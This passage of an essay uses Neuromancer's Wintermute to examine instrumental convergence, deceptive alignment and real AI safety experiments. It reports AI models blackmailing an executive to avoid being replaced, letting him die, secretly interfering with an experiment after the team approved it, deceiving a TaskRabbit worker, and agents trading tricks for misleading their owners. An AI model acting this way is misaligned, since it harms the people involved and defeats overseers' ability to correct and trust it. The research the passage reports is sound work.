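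Writers on the theory have long known about exceptions like this. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions that if two AIs share a goal, the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger in control. Wintermute's case differs slightly because its twin doesn't share its goal. Bostrom also suggests that for software that can copy itself and swap memories, survival might largely mean that its goals continue. Wintermute wouldn't survive even in that sense, because its goal is complete as soon as it succeeds.

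The theory is most useful for understanding how Wintermute treats people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are two leading advocates of halting the development of superintelligence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that a newly built superintelligence would hide what it was doing and hire people for small tasks that wouldn't arouse suspicion, with each person unaware of the others. Wintermute does something similar with its outside contractors. The clinic's surgeons don't know about the Moderns, and neither group knows about the Turkish policeman. The core crew has to work together, but Wintermute hides the target from them for as long as it can.

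Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to prefer plans that are fast and depend little on other agents' decisions. Wintermute waits twenty years to use a key and depends in the end on 3Jane's consent. It presumably would have preferred otherwise, since it remarks that everything would be simple if people were all like the Flatline. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to make hidden copies of itself, which Wintermute never does, perhaps because its owners and hardware don't allow it.

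### A worked example

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turn Omohundro's argument into a set of theorems. They divide a model universe into regions. An agent can act in each region, and some actions produce resources that it can use elsewhere. The agent scores the final state of every region, adds up the scores and picks the strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there can change that region's score.

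Suppose that humans live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and that the agent can take resources from it at no lasting cost. If those resources would let it score higher elsewhere, then every best strategy involves interfering with the humans' region. A further theorem shows that even an agent that cares about the region will interfere if taking the resources would raise its best possible score elsewhere by more than the largest difference that events in the humans' region can make to its score.

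An example with invented numbers shows how this might apply to Wintermute. An agent values the merger at 100 and gives nothing else any value. It can ask its owners' permission, which has a 2% chance of success. Or it can recruit people covertly and kill anyone who gets in the way, which has a 40% chance of success and causes five deaths on average. Each option's score is 100 times its chance of success, minus a weight $w$ for each expected death.

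As long as $w$ is zero, covert recruitment scores 40 and asking scores 2. Covert recruitment would still score 40 if it killed five hundred people instead of five. The agent may know exactly how many people will die and that they would rather live, but this knowledge doesn't affect its choice until deaths carry some weight.

Giving them a little weight isn't enough either. At $w = 5$, the covert plan still wins, 15 to 2. The plans tie when $40 - 5w = 2$, or $w = 7.6$, and above that the agent asks permission. This is a simple example of the theorem about caring, because the five deaths together have to outweigh the 38 points the agent gains by acting without its owners' knowledge.

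A real planner would have more than two options, so the table adds a gentler covert plan in which the agent still lies to people but makes some effort to avoid killing them.

| Option | Chance of merger | Expected deaths | Score | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit covertly, kill freely | 40% | 5 | $40 - 5w$ | $w$ is below 1.25 |
| Recruit covertly, avoid killing | 35% | 1 | $35 - w$ | $w$ is between 1.25 and 33 |
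| Ask the owners | 2% | 0 | 2 | $w$ is above 33 |

With the gentler plan available, a fairly small concern for life is enough to stop most of the killing. But the agent will now ask permission only if it values a life at least a third as much as the whole merger, because deaths are the only harm it counts. Lying to people and threatening them don't count against a plan, so anyone who wanted this agent to be honest would have to give lies a weight as well.

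The result also depends heavily on the owners. If Marie-France were alive and in charge, asking might have a 90% chance of success, and the agent would ask even with $w$ at zero, so it would seem obedient. After her husband strangles her, the chance drops to 2%, and the same agent with the same values starts recruiting a crew. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goals may turn "sinister" when its situation changes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise find that their agent trades with others only while it gains more by trading than it would by force.

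Readers can't determine Wintermute's value of $w$ from the novel. The murders of the Turing agents and the boy suggest that Wintermute gives people's lives a low weight, though not necessarily zero.

The ending doesn't settle this, although the merged AI pays Case and deals with the poison. An agent that valued only the merger would have no reason to do either afterward. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others could trust it, but this works only if they can check that it has that goal, and Case can't. The merged AI more likely has values Wintermute lacked, since half of it used to be Neuromancer.

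### Is Wintermute deceptively aligned?

Few people in AI safety seem to have written about Wintermute. Bostrom's 2012 paper never mentions it, and the field's stock examples are chess robots and machines that make paperclips. One likely reason is that these machines start with harmless goals, so any dangerous behaviour has to come from their reasoning about how to achieve them. Wintermute already wants something illegal, so it can't show that harmless goals lead to dangerous behaviour. Bostrom also warns against borrowing an AI's motives from fiction. He quotes Yudkowsky on old magazine covers, where monsters carried off women in torn dresses because the artist found the women attractive and assumed that a giant insect would too.

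The most direct comparison comes from an anonymous essay on the website AI Consciousness Tracker, which describes the novel's plot as an early case of "deceptive alignment". The essay isn't a reliable guide to the book, since it claims that Wintermute persuades its team without coercing anyone, when in fact Wintermute coerces Case. But other readers may well see deceptive alignment in the plot too, so the term is worth applying carefully.

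Developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well on some objective. The trained model may itself come to plan towards a goal, which may differ from that objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for such a model in 2019. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, describes how the model may then work out what its trainers reward and pursue that during training, so that it appears to share their objective and they don't modify its real goal.

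Wintermute does hide its aims from people who would stop it. It also keeps doing its assigned job, generating the ICE that protects the family's data, while it arranges for Case to break through. The resemblance mostly ends there. Gibson never describes any training, and nobody in the book adjusts Wintermute based on how it behaves, so it has no trainer to fool. And if Case is right that Marie-France gave Wintermute its goal on purpose, the goal isn't an accident of training that its makers overlooked.

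Wintermute is better described as a system with a secret plan than as a deceptively aligned one. The Registry comes closest to the role of a trainer, since Wintermute behaves well where the Registry might be looking. But the Registry can only destroy an AI, not reshape it, and hiding from it is simpler than passing trainers' tests without letting them change the system. An investigator who suspected deceptive alignment would study how developers had trained the model, while the Registry gets quite far with patent filings and travel records.

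### Whose goal is it?

Researchers call an AI "misaligned" if it wants or does the wrong thing, but they disagree about who decides what is wrong. Thorstad (2026) collects several definitions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and whether Wintermute counts as misaligned depends on which one is used.

Leonard Dung calls a model aligned if it has the goals its designers want it to have. If Marie-France wanted an AI that would unite with its twin, then Wintermute has stayed aligned for decades after her death. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. The law forbids what Wintermute wants, and Ashpool killed Marie-France, his wife, to prevent it, so on this definition the fault may lie with her wishes, even if Wintermute carries them out faithfully. Joe Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and results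 from a problem with the system's objectives. Marie-France may never have imagined that her AI would murder an eight-year-old. If so, the problem with its objective is that it specified an end without limiting the means.

Wintermute may not meet even Dung's definition. The hive Marie-France had in mind included her family, but the merger took place without them. Thorstad discusses a similar gap in real systems, where designers reward a stand-in for what they care about. Researchers once wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for how high the top of the red brick was. It learned to stand the red brick on end. If Marie-France thought of the merger as a step towards her family's immortality, Wintermute completed that step without including the family. The novel doesn't reveal what she specified, so this is a guess.

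Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the alignment problem roughly as making sure that AI agents want "what we want them to want". This works well enough when "we" agree, but the people with a claim on Wintermute include a woman, the husband who strangled her, a daughter who would rather not deal with ghosts, and an international police force. Wintermute can't be aligned with all of them, and the one it probably serves is dead. It is fair to call Wintermute misaligned with its living owners and with the law, but probably wrong to say it has escaped its maker's control.

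### The case against convergence

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence is as strong as Bostrom and Omohundro suggest. Gallow (2024) begins *Instrumental Divergence* by pointing out that showing something would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, for example, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and probably wouldn't work. Arbital's entry gives much the same warning, using the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which you have little reason to buy if a $400 ticket will also get you there.

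Gallow then tests the thesis with a superintelligent agent he calls Sia, whose desires are unknown. He treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. In a one-off decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, because every set of desires that favours one act has a mirror-image set that favours the other. This holds even if one act would save her life or make her rich.

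Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. When she faces a series of decisions, she is more likely to keep her current desires and to choose options that give her more choices later. Gallow shows that this last bias can lead her to risk death, so it isn't a wish to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more choices, so with randomly drawn desires she will tend to play.

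Gallow also gives simple examples of goals that don't produce the predicted behaviour. An agent whose only goal is its own death has no reason to protect itself if it can die at once. Wintermute is similar, but it can't reach its end at once, so it has to stay alive for a long time first.

Critics objected to the random draw. In an online exchange about the paper, Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, trying to be charitable to the thesis, and invited them to suggest a better one. That's a reasonable challenge, but the critics are right that developers don't choose an AI's desires at random. Gallow himself thinks it fair to suspect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. This is awkward for both sides, since Bostrom's argument also starts from not knowing what the AI wants.

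Tarsney offers the fullest reply. He keeps the idea of randomly chosen goals but asks about power, which he takes to cover most of the items on Bostrom's list. He models an agent facing a branching series of choices and chance events, and shows that power, on several definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal. He also proves that this result is of limited help, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it ultimately wants. For example, Riviera, a treacherous drug addict, would be a liability to an AI that wanted money, and is an asset to Wintermute only because it needs an invitation from 3Jane.

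According to Tarsney, instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Wintermute isn't one of them, since it can't open a mechanical lock without help.

Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AI threatens humanity, he argues, one has to show that many AIs would seek power and that they would seek so much of it that humanity permanently lost control. He finds no argument that establishes this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a nation-state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, because it may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere.

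The worked example partly supports this, since a modest weight on lives ruled out the most violent plan but not the lying. Wintermute has few of the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. It has Molly and Case rob Sense/Net, and fourteen people die. But it stops well short of the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind. The merged AI doesn't seem to want control of humanity, so the novel can illustrate how a single-minded agent might hurt people who are useful to it or in its way, but it doesn't support the larger claim that such an agent would take over.

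Thorstad's evidence that real systems are less single-minded is weaker. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o, already far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but not that it would act on it. Wintermute can usually give the right answer too, as it does when it reassures Case, who has asked who will pay him.

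Others have attacked particular steps of the argument. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it still has. Bostrom could answer that the agent chooses while it still has the goal and can see that dropping it would make success less likely. The dispute hardly matters for Wintermute, because Wintermute describes its goal as a compulsion and shows no sign of being able to drop it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

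These objections barely weaken the explanation of Wintermute's own conduct. Gallow and Tarsney ask what to expect from an agent when nobody knows its goals, but a reader of *Neuromancer* knows what Wintermute wants, who stands in its way and how little it seems to care about them. That is enough to explain its lies and killings without a general law. The objections do weaken the inference from Wintermute to other AIs, which may want different things, or want several things at once and give some weight to the people around them. Gallow concludes that nobody can work this out by reasoning alone, and that researchers will have to investigate what desires AI systems are likely to have.

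## Experiments and incidents with real AI systems

Gallow leaves it to researchers to find out what AI systems are likely to want. Those wants are hard to observe, but researchers now have a fair amount of evidence about what the systems do when a person blocks them or has something they need. Most of it concerns AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate software and can take many steps without a person approving each one.

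### Hiring people

The best-known case of an AI recruiting somebody by deceit is from early 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gather resources and act on its own. According to OpenAI's system card, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not admit that it was and should invent an excuse. It said it had trouble with its eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

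Wintermute does much the same when it hires people through Armitage, whom they take for an ordinary if rather blank employer. The test shows that GPT-4 could invent a useful lie at the right moment. It is weaker evidence that the model could have organised the hiring, because a researcher operated the browser and helped it.

By 2026 an agent could place the advertisement without that help. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software post jobs and pay people to do them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job posts visible there on February 20 and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, but some of the activity is hard to explain that way. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another, under the name Bubo Dangerson, wrote "I need a body"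 and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

Some of the jobs were dishonest, such as standing in for someone else at job interviews. But the strongest evidence of abuse points to human operators. The study found only suggestive signs of agents pursuing aims their owners hadn't approved.

Workers on RentAHuman can't reliably tell who is hiring them. The site's data labels 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used the software channels. In *Neuromancer*, Molly has a similar problem with Armitage and pays the Panther Moderns to look into it. For now, the workers' more immediate problem is getting paid. Posters had filled very few of the 12,049 places they offered. One of the researchers applied for a job, completed it, and never heard back. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter's two days of work on the site, which earned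 nothing.

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, has produced a more orderly example. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna needed people to do the physical work, so it advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to the company's account quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna hired two full-time workers, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection.

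Luna, like Wintermute, hired people to do physical work it couldn't do itself. But Luna's workers have a human employer they can complain to, and these reports describe no attempt to trick or threaten them. An AI that needs people to do a job evidently doesn't have to treat them as Wintermute treats Case.

### Threats

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of whether AI models would resort to blackmail. It gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an email agent at a fictional company, and told them to serve American interests. The company's emails showed that it was moving away from that goal. An executive named Kyle was going to wipe Alex at five that afternoon and install a replacement with different aims. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

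Nobody told the models to use this information, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. Llama 4 Maverick never did with that wording of the prompt.

The models searched the emails for a weakness, much as Wintermute searched Case's records, and then threatened what Kyle most wanted to protect. In at least one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 also adopted the persona of an automated security system, writing to Kyle's wife instead of Kyle and citing a company policy that didn't exist.

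When Anthropic removed both the threat to the model and the conflict over goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. This suggests that the blackmail in other versions of the test wasn't simply a reaction to a compromising email.

Another variation fits the theory of instrumental goals less well. Anthropic gave the models no particular goal and told them that the replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. An agent that cares only about its goal should accept such a successor. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86 of 100 runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped altogether. Some models doubted the assurance about the replacement, which an agent protecting its goal might reasonably do. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Wintermute, which expects to cease to exist when it succeeds, is closer to Bostrom's theoretical agent than these models were.

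Anthropic also tested whether models would let Kyle die. In this version, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, he is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Wintermute kills Armitage in a similar way, through its control of a lifeboat hatch.

The blackmail scenario is also contrived, though less so. The researchers kept revising their prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and they closed off the alternatives by implying that honest argument had failed and that nobody could overrule Kyle in time. They say that models generally preferred ethical means when these were available. The 96% rate therefore measures what Claude Opus 4 did when the researchers had deliberately restricted its options, and it doesn't estimate the chance of blackmail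 in an ordinary office. It does show that the model can resort to blackmail under some conditions. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the rate only to 37%.

Low scores on such a test can also mislead, because a model can learn to pass it without learning to behave well in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

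Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models. In one simulation, an agent working for a research team at an AI company objects to an experiment, and the team then approves it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Only one of the other eleven models hid an intervention, and it did so once. Many of the eleven interfered without permission but told the team.

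Gemini's hidden interference resembles Wintermute's conduct towards its owners more closely than the blackmail does. Wintermute keeps generating the Tessier-Ashpools' ICE while plotting against it, so they see a system working normally. In another simulation, agents coached people to disclose confidential information, the closest parallel in these studies to Wintermute's use of human proxies. Twenty runs per model are too few to rank the models, and the researchers were deliberately searching for failures. Some models may look better only because nobody found a scenario that would have made them fail.

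When Anthropic published its blackmail study, it knew of no such behaviour outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used graphing program, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

Incidents like the one at matplotlib show that an agent can try to coerce somebody without a researcher setting up the situation. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the agents that did nothing after being rejected. Outsiders also have difficulty telling how far an agent's owner shaped its behaviour, as the Flatline did with Tessier-Ashpool and its AI.

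### Persuasion fitted to the person

Wintermute uses profiles of people to tailor its approach to them, and Armitage uses Case's in their first serious conversation. It is less clear than one might expect whether this kind of tailoring helps real AI systems.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to changed its persuasiveness by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, helped much more. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

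In a smaller trial from the same year, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found more benefit from personal information. They had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in about 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

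Both trials measured opinions after a short conversation. Wintermute needs Case to risk his life for weeks and can draw on his medical forecast and memories, so neither result transfers directly. But the larger trial casts some doubt on whether knowing a person well is enough to control him. Gibson's plot doesn't rely on that idea, since Wintermute puts poison in Case's arteries despite having an accurate profile of him.

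### What agents post about humans

Wintermute sometimes reveals its opinion of people, as when it remarks on how predictable the Flatline is. Researchers can now read many such remarks by real AI agents on Moltbook, a social network where the agents post and reply to one another.

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, picked out sentences that seemed to generalise about humans from an archive of about 1.1 million posts and as many comments, then had GPT-5.1 classify them. The model accepted 10,943 of them. Slightly more than half were descriptions, mostly neutral, such as remarks on what humans tend to assume. The other 5,248 were judgements, about 73% of them negative. Most concerned competence. Agents wrote that humans are slow, forgetful and unable to check work done at machine speed.

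Xu and colleagues also found a small number of posts about managing one's owner. One agent described running its cooling fan at full speed whenever its owner entered the room, so the owner would think it was working hard. In the replies, other agents offered more tricks, such as pausing before answering because people trust slow answers more. Elsewhere, a few agents called for rebellion or described human supervision as a leash.

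The researchers selected sentences that already looked like stereotypes from a far larger body of posts about other things, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that 73% of agents look down on people. The events described in the posts, such as the fan spinning, may not have happened, and some agents may be playing a character their owners gave them. The survey is better evidence of which ideas are circulating, and it contains some hints that they spread. Of 36 commented-on posts that used insults such as "meatbags", 11 drew replies with the same kind of insult, and in five of those cases the replying agent had not used one before.

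Moltbook's agents mostly complain that humans are bad at supervising. Wintermute's complaint is that people don't do what it expects, and it has little trouble with its supervisors until the Turing agents arrive.

### Twenty years for a key

None of these systems has attempted anything as long as Wintermute's scheme. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) found that the best model then available succeeded half the time on tasks of about one hour, and that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months.

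Wintermute kept track of the Chubb key for twenty years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 40,000 hours, or a little over fifteen doublings from one hour. If the length of tasks AI models can complete kept doubling at the pace METR measured in its 2025 paper, models would reach 40,000-hour tasks about nine years after the paper.

This calculation shouldn't be taken very seriously. Progress has sped up since 2025, and METR's tasks are largely software problems with checkable answers. More importantly, Wintermute spent most of the twenty years waiting rather than working on the key. Waiting requires almost no labour from a skilled person, so it adds very little to the task's length as METR measures it. The scheme required Wintermute to keep one aim for decades and recognise when a forgotten key became useful.

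Luna, an AI agent managing a shop, spent months giving one employee warnings and extra training without taking any contractual action. The Next Web reports that it recommended dismissal only after somebody reminded it of its own rules, and people at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna's record suggests that present agents have some trouble following through on policies they already have, which is close to the opposite of Wintermute's patience. A single shop can't establish what agents in general can do.

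### Stories in the training data

Another possible explanation for any resemblance between Wintermute and a real model is that the model learned the behavior from fiction. Language models train on huge amounts of text, including a great deal about artificial minds that deceive their makers.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, then recall those decisions from memory. *Neuromancer* is among the 824 works on the list, so the model associated Gibson's title with a machine making moral choices, though it may not have remembered the plot correctly. The researchers admit that some recollections were wrong, including the reason Skynet gives for its nuclear strike in *The Terminator*.

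Wintermute doesn't appear in the part of the benchmark that produced the main results. Three people labelled answers to 51 questions drawn from six other works, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *WALL-E*. They approved of only 21.2% of the fictional machines' decisions. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which answers were desirable, it agreed with them 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when given the best set of written rules to follow. Sermanet and colleagues take this as a sign that modern AI is much better aligned than its fictional counterparts, and that capable systems are unlikely to misunderstand what people want.

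But Gemini was grading answers, while the machines in the stories had to act. Several models in Anthropic's study acknowledged that an action was wrong and chose it anyway. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called using Kyle's affair "risky and unethical" but still recommended it. Wintermute doesn't misunderstand instructions either, so good comprehension would not have prevented its crimes.

Kutasov and colleagues examined more directly whether fiction affects behaviour by investigating why Claude 4 models had blackmailed Kyle. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no practice in using tools to act. In an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned earlier, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved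 worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then gave models new stories in which AIs behave well. The stories reduced misconduct even though they were not about blackmail and didn't resemble the test. A larger set, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) emphasizes the novels, and the company's own publicity encouraged this. The experiment supports a weaker claim. Adding good stories changed how a model behaved, which makes it plausible that bad stories had an influence, but the researchers didn't test the effect of removing the bad ones. Training without any fiction also worked. Examples in which Claude advises a person about an ethical dilemma brought misconduct close to zero.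 Someone who thinks the models reasoned their way to blackmail could accept all of these results and say that the training gave them better values to reason with.

One of Anthropic's earlier results counts against the simplest version of the idea, that the models were knowingly playing a part. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. A model that was only playing a part should have been at least as willing to misbehave in a scene it took for fiction. Anthropic points out that the model's statements may not reflect what its processing depended on. A model could also take the situation as real and still get its idea of how an AI behaves from novels.

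Where the model got the idea would make no difference to Kyle, but it matters for the comparison with Wintermute. If a model blackmails people after training on stories about scheming machines, its behavior is not independent evidence that the stories were right. Incidents outside the laboratory have the same problem, since the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer presumably ran on a model trained on much the same books.
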